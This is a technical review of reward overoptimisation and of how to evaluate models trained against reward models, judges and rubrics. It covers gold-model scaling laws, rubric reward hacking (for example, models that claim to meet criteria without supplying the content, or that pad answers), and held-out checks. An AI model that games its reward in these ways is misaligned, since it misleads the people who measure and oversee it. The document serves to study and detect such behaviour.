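Testing a model on more problems or sampling more answers doesn't measure how much the result would change if the developers trained the model again. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the seeds only for sampling from finished models. Ma, Liang and colleagues repeated the training itself, using five seeds for each of three methods that teach a model to use a search engine. The standard deviation between runs was 0.6 to 1.0 points on the largest tests and 2.2 to 2.8 points on a test of 125 questions. Averaged over seven tests,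 their method scored 42.8% and an earlier reinforcement learning method scored 40.4%, each with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The difference of 2.4 points has a standard error of about 0.5 with five runs of each method. With one run each, the standard error would be about 1.1, and the same difference would be much less convincing.

Control conditions also need repeated training runs, and random rewards may need more runs than real ones. Mao and colleagues' 80% result came from one run in a group of 16, and a random sample of three runs from that group would miss it 81% of the time.

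## How does a rising reward part from the goal it stands for?

Comparison runs can show that a reward caused a gain, but overoptimisation may undo it as training continues. To find when the decline starts, an evaluator has to measure the intended goal many times during training, which is too expensive if people do all the judging. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, and much of the later research on overoptimisation uses the same method.

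### A reward model in place of people

The large reward model had 6 billion parameters, and its developers had trained it on people's choices between replies. Gao and colleagues froze it, called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the true measure of quality. The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of replies to a broad range of instructions.
2. The gold model scored both replies in each pair, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons and kept 10% for testing.
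3. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the comparisons. Each of these is a proxy for the gold model, just as an ordinary reward model is a proxy for people.
4. They optimised the language model against one proxy at a time and tracked its gold score, which played no part in the optimisation.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies to imitate the way human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully.

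In the fourth step, the team optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which only selects the reply with the highest proxy score from n samples. Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

### Finding the peak

Gao and colleagues shifted the gold scores so that the initial model's average was zero. They measured how far the model had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial model. Two formulas fitted the gold scores:

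$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises early on, and β sets how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. Each method has its own values. The team found the formulas by trial and error. It chose the first using values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested it on new data, where it predicted the scores well up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The second formula cannot hold very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

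Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of βd.

With invented coefficients, if α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.2 for reinforcement learning, also invented values, the peak is at d = 7.4, or about 55 nats.

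| KL divergence, in nats | Gold score: best-of-n | Gold score: reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 9 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| 55 | – | 1.48 |
| 100 | – | 1.39 |

The real curves differed in the same way. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, but peaked at a higher gold score. A divergence that is safe for reinforcement learning can therefore be far past the peak for best-of-n. When the team plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

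The divergences for best-of-n come from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. By this formula, reaching the peak in the example takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and reaching 25 nats would take about 200 billion. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula gives an upper bound, not the exact divergence. It can far exceed the true divergence when a model has few possible replies. If a model has only two equally likely replies, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples.

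### What moves the peak

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. For reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant as the proxy grew, while β fell smoothly. Small changes in β have a large effect on the peak because β appears in an exponent. In the example, reducing β from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the peak from 55 to 106 nats and raises the gold score there from 1.48 to 1.86.

More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Four passes over one set of comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while a single pass over four times as many improved it substantially.

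The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion, so it gained less from optimisation, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes.

A KL penalty raised the proxy score that the model reached at a given divergence from its starting point, but not the gold score. The gold score depended only on that divergence, so the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping training early. The team warns that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, so it is weak evidence against KL penalties in general.

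Developers can also pause training, collect new comparisons on the current model's replies and train a new proxy. If α and β stay the same in every round and the rounds' distances sum to d, splitting a run into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. In the example, three rounds would raise the score at 55 nats from 1.48 to 3.10. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a gold model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

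### Selection on noise

A proxy can mislead even if its errors are pure chance. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z. Choosing replies with high proxy scores then favours good replies, but also replies whose noise happens to be high. If X and Z are both normally distributed, the expected gold score of a reply with proxy score s is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(s-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

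If both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the fraction is one half. The best of 100 replies then has an average proxy score of about 3.5 and an average gold score of about 1.8. With 1,000 replies, the averages are about 4.6 and 2.3. The proxy overstates the gain by more as the number of replies grows, but the gold score still rises because the fraction is always positive.

Noise of this kind can therefore explain why the gold score lags behind the proxy score, but not why it falls. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may score longer answers higher however long they get. Optimisation then makes the model's answers longer than people find useful.

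The argument also depends on how common extreme errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, compare light-tailed errors, where extreme values are very rare, with heavy-tailed errors, where they are much more common. They prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the KL penalty can raise quality without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, pushing scores ever higher can eventually return average quality to the initial model's level. The KL divergence may stay small when this happens, because a model can get a very high average score by producing a few extreme outputs slightly more often.

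Rare, large scoring errors can raise the reward while lowering quality. Suppose, in a simplified case, that a bug adds 100 points to one reply in a thousand, whatever its quality, and the proxy otherwise matches the gold score exactly. If gold scores follow a standard normal distribution, the reply with the highest proxy score out of 100 has an average gold score of 2.27. Out of 1,000 replies, that average falls to 1.37, because the top-scoring reply is now usually one with the extra 100 points.

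If the proxy's errors don't depend on what the replies contain, keeping only replies that score above a threshold cannot lower average quality, because among replies with the same error, the better ones pass. If the gold score falls below the initial model's, either the errors depend on the replies' content or training has damaged the model in some other way.

Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models and found mostly light tails, which suggests that the models' errors are light-tailed too. They also doubt that these errors are independent of quality in practice. Unfamiliar replies therefore seem a more likely cause of the observed falls in quality than rare, extreme errors.

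### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but the same rise and fall occurs, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using three of these methods and seven settings for how far the model could move from its starting point. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

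Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The models with the most freedom to diverge did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data, so a developer who tested them only after the full pass would have missed the peak. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the results are better evidence that a peak exists than that either formula is right.

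The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, overoptimised almost at once, whereas Gao and colleagues found that the language model's size hardly affected the peak. The difference may be because a DPO model acts as its own reward model, so making it smaller weakens both the language model and the reward model.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derived one by treating the task as a choice among replies with normally distributed gold scores. If a model may move K nats from the initial model, and the proxy learned from M comparisons, the average gain in gold score is at most

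$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores and p is the share of all replies that would suit a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M different replies, so the data reveal nothing about the rest. The expected maximum of N normal scores is also at most σ√(2 log N) above their average, which is where the logarithm comes from.

The smaller of K and log M sets the ceiling on the gain. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the initial model cannot raise the ceiling and risks overoptimisation. A developer should therefore allow about 2.3 nats more divergence for every tenfold increase in comparisons. Going by √log M alone, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain only about 40% larger than 600 do.

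In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the rule's curve in √log M explained 95–99% of the variation in the peak gold score. It still fitted well when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, though a curve in log M fitted equally well for the smallest proxy. The tests used only replies selected or reweighted from the initial model's output, so they do not show that a model trained by reinforcement learning follows the same rule. The formula also gives a ceiling on the gain but does not predict when a particular run will start to decline.

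### Accurate judges can give poor rewards

Developers often choose a reward model or judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this practice in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, then used each in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. More accurate proxies tended to give better results, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n but only 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Proxies of similar accuracy could produce quite different models.

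Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, are also a limited guide to how well a reward model works in reinforcement learning. A low score roughly indicated a poor reward model, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results in training. Even reward models with top scores often failed to improve the model being trained if they were built on a different base model.

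One explanation is that a reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks replies, while training also depends on how far apart it scores them. Suppose a model gives two replies equally often. If one reward model scores the better reply 0.02 higher and another scores it 1 point higher, both have perfect accuracy, but the first initially pushes the model toward the better reply only one-fiftieth as strongly.

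Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow whenever the scores of a model's likely replies vary too little. In one experiment, they compressed a gold model's scores without changing their order. Training on these scores, which still ranked every pair of replies correctly, raised the gold score more slowly than training on proxies that ranked only 59–66% of the initial model's reply pairs correctly. The best reward model also differed between initial models, because the variation depends on which replies are likely. In longer runs, however, the gold score stopped rising sooner under the less accurate proxies and could then fall.

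Raychev, Lile and Rafailov reported in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) that more accurate judges usually trained worse models. They studied creative writing, using a gold model trained on Reddit votes on stories. Some judges reasoned before choosing the better of two stories, and others gave only an answer. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test at every size. The team then used the judges to train story-writing models by online DPO, in which the model writes two new stories for each prompt and learns from the judge's choice.

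The answer-only judges led to a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. Their average advantage across all eight was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The 95% interval for the difference was above zero in five settings. Accuracy was also a poor guide for choosing between saved versions of a judge. One reasoning judge gave better training at 79.2% accuracy than later at 82.3%.

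This is good evidence against ranking judges by a fixed test, but weaker evidence that answer-only judges are better in general. The two kinds of judge learned by different methods, and the gold model was itself an answer-only judge, so it may have shared preferences with the other answer-only judges. A different model compared outputs from two of the settings and preferred those trained with answer-only judges in only 42 of 80 cases.

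Liu, Yu and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with another gold model in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Answer-only judges of every size led to overoptimisation, while reasoning judges trained on the gold model's reasoning led to high gold scores. But reasoning judges trained only by reinforcement learning, as Raychev and colleagues' were, also led to overoptimisation. The fixed test again failed to predict the outcome. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold model, an answer-only judge that led to overoptimisation scored 87.8, higher than the 85.9 of a reasoning judge that led to high gold scores.

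### Measuring throughout training

A single measurement at the end of training can hide a large decline. Raychev and colleagues trained one model with a reasoning judge. Between steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the model rose from 1,808 to 1,971, while the gold model's rating of it fell from 803 to 501. On the Elo scale, a drop that large means the gold model would rate the earlier version's stories higher about 85% of the time.

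Comparing two methods only at the end of their runs can also rank them wrongly. A second model was trained with a similar judge that had not been trained on the gold model's labels. Its best gold rating was 542, against 803 for the model whose judge had that training, and at step 450 it trailed by 414 to 577. At step 460, however, it led by 542 to 501, so a comparison at that step alone would wrongly suggest that training the judge did harm.

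Evaluators should score saved versions of the model throughout the run, using a measure that training did not optimise, and plot these scores beside the training reward. If the scores are still rising at the last version, evaluators can't yet tell where they peak. Plotting the scores against KL divergence as well helps to compare runs of the same training method.

Choosing the version with the highest outside score also selects for noise in that score. Suppose a run has 47 saved versions, all equally good, and each measured rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of 20 points. On average, the highest-rated version will be rated more than 40 points too high. An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the version using one set of prompts and reporting its score on another.

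### The gold model can be wrong too

A gold model makes it easy to measure often, but it too was trained on limited data. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between people's recorded choices and what they really want. They also note that different reward models may be strongly correlated. If the gold model and a proxy share a flaw, both scores rise when the language model exploits it, and the outputs seem to improve.

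The gold model that Raychev and colleagues used agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories. That figure is weak evidence of how well it judges the stories that a model writes after long training. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of a model opened with the same line.

Liu and colleagues found a more serious failure, in which outputs got high gold scores by exploiting the gold model's errors rather than by being better replies. They discovered this by reading the outputs, since the gold scores had only improved.

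## What has to be held out when the scoring is automatic?

Liu and colleagues found that keeping a judge out of training does not guarantee a reliable evaluation. An automatic score depends on the prompts, the kind of task, the judge model, the judge's training data and the criteria it applies. An evaluator can hold out any of these, and each choice tests for a different fault.

| What the evaluator holds out | Fault that a lower score can reveal |
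|---|---|
| Prompts | The model fitted its training prompts too closely |
| Kinds of task | The gain depends on features of the training tasks |
| Judge model | The model exploits the errors of one judge |
| Judge's training data | The model exploits errors that any judge would learn from those data |
| Criteria | The model meets the listed criteria but gets worse in ways they leave out |

Changing one layer at a time helps identify why scores differ. If two judges score the same answers by the same criteria and disagree, the difference must come from the judges.

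### New prompts and new kinds of task

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested how much new prompts of the same kind can reveal. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another directly on its test problems, then scored both on the test problems. Their "oracle performance gap" is

$$\text{OPG}=\frac{P_{\text{test}}-P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}},$$

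where P is accuracy on the test problems and the subscript gives the problems used in training. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. DeepScaler is a collection of mathematics problems, and HeadQA consists of healthcare questions.

| Benchmark | Initial model | Trained on the training problems | Trained on the test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
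| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

Training on the test problems themselves brought almost no advantage. Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer separate better methods from worse ones. The result could also mean that the training generalised well within each benchmark, since a reward for the final answer gives a model little to memorise. Yue and colleagues found that longer training can still overfit. Either way, a gain on new MATH problems is mainly evidence of improvement on similar problems.

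To test more distant problems, the team sorted 44,785 problems by meaning and trained on the 2,000 closest to the centre of one cluster. It built five test sets of 80 problems each, at increasing distances from that centre. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.3 points on the nearest set, 6.5, 5.0 and 1.3 on the next three, and lost 2.5 on the farthest. A 3-billion-parameter model went from a gain of 2.3 points on the nearest set to a loss of 3.8 on the farthest. The steady decline in both models is convincing, but the losses on the farthest set amount to only two or three problems out of 80.

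Averages can hide this kind of difference. When the team trained five copies of a model, each on one difficulty level of MATH, their average scores across all levels were nearly identical. But the copies trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones, while those trained on hard problems did well on both. Reporting a score for each level would reveal this.

Chen and colleagues also rewrote MATH problems so that each stated a false rule, such as a different order of operations, and counted an answer as correct only if it followed that rule. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.2% on the rewritten problems, compared with 74.8% on ordinary ones. The drop shows a weakness in the fine-tuned model, but an evaluator can't attribute it to reinforcement learning without knowing how far the initial model's score drops.

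### Holding out the judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues kept the prompts, answers and rubrics the same and changed only the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts, with one run per subject using a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one using a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. Three larger models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) formed a panel that was not used in training.

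They measured how often the model earned new credit that it did not deserve. They compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. For criterion k of prompt i, let N be 1 if the training verifier credits the criterion at the current checkpoint but did not at the previous one, and 0 otherwise. Let J be 1 if all three panel members reject it, and let w be its weight. Then

$$\text{Exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_{i,k}w_{ik}N_{ik}J_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k}w_{ik}N_{ik}}.$$

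For example, if a model gains credit for criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the first, the rate is 5/10, or 50%. This estimate is cautious because the panel must be unanimous.

| Measure | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on the initial model's answers: medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel on the initial model's answers: science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
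| Exploitation rate: medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate: science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The exploitation rate in medicine rose by a similar amount, about 25 points, in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

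The rate can rise because real learning slows, even if the model is not exploiting more errors. Suppose a model gains 16 deserved credits and 10 undeserved ones of equal weight between two checkpoints, a rate of 38%. If it gains only 5 deserved credits and another 10 undeserved ones over the next interval, the rate rises to 67%. Evaluators should therefore read the rate alongside the two reward curves.

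Scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, were separate evidence of harm. Another judge, GPT-4.1, scored the initial model at 0.214. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to classify 53,447 undeserved credits. In 36%, the verifier credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that gave a dose but not the required warning. In 35%, it credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. The strong verifier made about one-seventh as many of these errors as the weak one, in nearly the same proportions.

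The panel can also be wrong. The team compared each judge with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, compared with 80.2 and 80.1 for the strong verifier and 76.3 and 74.5 for the weak one. When the panel rejects credit that the strong verifier gave, the panel may well be wrong, so the rates of 15–28% are hard to interpret. The evidence against the weak verifier is better because both the expert verdicts and the HealthBench results support it. However, each setting had only one training run.

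*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a cheaper check that holds out both the judge and the benchmark. Every 20 training steps, the training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) graded the same answers to prompts from a benchmark not used in training. The team tracked the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two scores, the share of criteria that only the training judge accepted, and the training reward on the full rubric.

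Yang and colleagues argue that a judge's fixed bias would shift its score by a constant amount, so it cannot explain why one score falls while the other rises, as happened in both medicine and science. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors could still change as the outputs change. They therefore also looked at which criteria the training judge over-credited and how the outputs had changed, and found signs of template-like shortcuts.

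Their remedy is to hold out a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. For Qwen3-8B, holding out about half raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine. The training reward barely differed between these runs, at 94.8 and 95.7 in science and 98.0 and 97.6 in medicine.

### A check that needs no outside judge

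Mahmoud and colleagues also proposed a diagnostic that uses only the model's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, drew ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and computed how probable the same model found those answers with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}_{o}\big[\ell_{\text{without rubric}}(o)-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}(o)\big].$$

Here o is an answer drawn with the rubric, and ℓ is its average log-probability per token. If Δ is −0.3, a typical token is about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it. The closer Δ is to zero, the less removing the rubric changes what the model writes.

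Within each of the four main runs, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score. With the weak verifier, Δ peaked in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training verifier's score kept rising until the end or close to it, so it was not useful for deciding when to stop.

The method works because a model can often follow a rubric it can see. In medicine, the panel gave the initial model 0.75 when it had the rubric, whereas no checkpoint without the rubric reached 0.40. But if the rubric rewards the wrong things, the comparison answers will have the same fault, and Δ may improve as the model gets worse.

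### Several judges can share a blind spot

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with several rewards, including HPS, GDino and ORM. HPS is a network trained on people's choices between images, GDino detects whether the requested objects are present, and ORM is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

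Each reward mainly improved scores of its own type. Training on HPS raised HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered scores for composition and prompt match. Training on GDino or ORM had the opposite effect. An evaluator who used only scorers similar to the reward would have missed the declines. Training on HPS and GDino together gave steadier, more moderate gains but only partly solved the problem.

With every reward, the generator produced artefacts such as distorted objects, duplicated limbs and bodies merged with other things. To see whether existing scorers could detect them, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one flawed image for the same prompt. The table includes two general measures of image quality, MANIQA and DeQA, and UnifiedReward, which scores both quality and how well the image matches the prompt.

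| Scorer | Scored the clean image higher | Tied | Scored the flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |

Choosing at random would pick the clean image about 101 times, give or take 7. HPS and DeQA did no better than chance, while MANIQA and the aesthetic predictor scored the flawed image higher more often than chance would explain. GDino and ORM gave both images the same score in about 70% of pairs but usually scored the clean one higher in the rest, so they mostly failed to detect artefacts rather than rewarding them. ImageReward did best, but still scored the flawed image higher in 62 pairs.

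Averaging several judges reduces only the errors that they don't share. If m judges have errors of equal variance σ², and each pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\Big).$$

If the correlation between judges is 0.5, averaging four of them reduces the variance to 62.5% of a single judge's, and adding more can't bring it below 50%. If none of the judges can detect a duplicated limb, their scores may all rise while such limbs become more common.

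Automatic judges are more likely to miss the same fault when they share components. HPS and PickScore are both versions of CLIP, a network that relates images to text, fine-tuned on human preferences, and the aesthetic predictor also uses CLIP's features. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated judges. *ReCAST* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method of weighting image rewards improved the scores from every held-out judge, and that a separate language-model judge also preferred its images. These results are better evidence than the training rewards alone, but they cannot rule out a fault that all of those judges miss.

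Hong and colleagues built a new scorer by optimising the instructions given to a vision-language model, using about 200 labelled images. It scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to HPS training raised the smaller Janus-Pro model's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58, as measured by GPT-4o, another outside judge, but the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

Ratings from the same judge, GPT-4o, only partly support the researchers' account of the damage. After training on HPS alone, the smaller generator's realism score rose from 0.36 to 0.45, even though the researchers found its images over-saturated and distorted. The larger generator's score fell from 0.55 to 0.47. HPS training may have improved the smaller model's realism overall despite the artefacts, or GPT-4o may have overlooked them. Human ratings of the same images could help settle this.

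### Splitting the judge's training data

Judges can share errors because they learned from the same data. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, devised a way to separate this from errors peculiar to one judge. Drug designers often train a model to predict whether a molecule will act on a chosen protein, then use the predicted probability to guide a program that generates new molecules. Renz and colleagues divided the known molecules into two parts and trained three models to predict the same property:

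- The optimisation model learned from the first part, and its score guided the generator.
- The model-control model learned from the same part but did not guide the generator.
- The data-control model learned from the second part and did not guide the generator either.

If only the optimisation score rises, the generator is exploiting the errors of one model. If the model-control score also rises but the data-control score does not, the generator is exploiting patterns specific to the first part of the data, such as a fragment that happens to be common among the active molecules there. If all three rise, the gain carries over to new data from the same source, but all three models could still share errors caused by how chemists collected the data.

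The generators produced molecules with high optimisation scores but low control scores. Renz and colleagues also showed that a trivial method, which made tiny changes to molecules from the training set, beat every model but one on GuacaMol, a benchmark for molecule generators. It did so because the benchmark's test of novelty was too lenient. Running a trivial baseline like this is an easy way to find out whether a high score means much.

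*Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (2022) reproduced the gap with three generators on data for three proteins, then questioned its cause. Its researchers set aside 10% of the molecules before training any of the three predictive models, then compared the models' scores on them. The scores disagreed even on these molecules, which no generator had produced. The set-aside molecules with the top 5% of optimisation scores were also more similar to one of the two parts of the data than to the other. The study concludes that the gap came from the predictive models, not the generators.

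A gap between the optimisation and control scores is therefore not enough to show that a generator has learned to exploit the scoring model. Choosing molecules with high scores also selects those that the model overrates by chance, as in the earlier example of a noisy proxy. Evaluators should first measure how much the two scores differ on ordinary outputs with equally high optimisation scores. Only a larger gap on the fine-tuned model's outputs suggests that training made the problem worse. The optimisation score is misleading for the chemist whether the gap comes from chance or from training.

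A developer who trains a reward model on human comparisons can use the same design by keeping half of the comparisons for a control model. This is rarely possible with judges bought from other companies, because evaluators usually don't know what training data those judges share.

### Holding out the criteria

Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly will miss whatever the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical model trained with the strong verifier. When the panel of three models judged answers by the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the initial model's answer on 78.4%.

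The ratings given without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80, and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only about 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

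The judging without a rubric was not neutral, however, because the instructions asked the judges to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. Different wording might have produced a smaller reversal. Overall quality also fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench questions, compared with 1.02 on the study's own prompts.

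*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal using criteria written by physicians. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, and one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. "Coverage" used detailed criteria written for each question, similar to the training rubrics. "Appropriateness" used criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. After training, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for the case.

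The study attributes much of the fall to adding up points across criteria. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for telling a patient to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of ten minor pieces of advice. An answer that gives all the minor advice but doesn't mention an ambulance scores 10/15, or 0.67, while one that says only to call an ambulance scores 5/15, or 0.33. The study tested this explanation by changing how the reward combined the criteria.

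| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that count only if all are met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Criteria rewritten as groups with conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

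Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss, while shorter answers recovered very little. This is good evidence that how the criteria are combined matters, but every trained version still scored far below the initial model on appropriateness. In science, grouping the original criteria helped much less than rewriting them.

Developers can look for this fault before training. The researchers edited the initial model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward. Naming an item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than the change of about 1 point from rewording an answer while keeping its meaning.

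The study also shows why an outside judge should come from a different model family. A judge from the same family as the training judge measured a smaller loss of appropriateness. This judge passed the answer where DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and on nearly half after training.

### Judge settings that can change the result

A judge that compares two answers may favour the one it reads first. If it chooses the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and the fine-tuned model's answer always comes first, that model will seem to win 60% of comparisons. Judging every pair in both orders removes this advantage. Mahmoud and colleagues averaged the two results, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* counted a win only if both orders agreed.

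Leaving out undecided pairs can also make a preference look stronger than it is. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the initial model in 90.3% of decided pairs, but about 134 of the 300 pairs were undecided, so the initial model won about half of all pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the initial model in 1.2% of decided pairs. Judging each pair in both orders cannot resolve this disagreement between the judges. Evaluators should report the number of undecided pairs and give each judge's result separately.

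Length needs its own control because judges may reward long answers for their length alone. The evaluator can compare only answers of similar length, or generate both models' answers again under the same token limit, though this doesn't make the lengths equal. Such controls can hide harm caused by length itself, since a patient may miss urgent advice in a long reply. It is best to report results both with and without the control.

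The judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares two models trained with rubric rewards. One had often learned to claim that its answer met the rubric without supplying the content. Keyword matching flagged 75.2% of its answers, compared with 1.7% of the other model's. The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for such claims. The first model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other's fell from 0.894 to 0.889. Evaluators should settle on the instructions before comparing models, and regrade every model if they change them.

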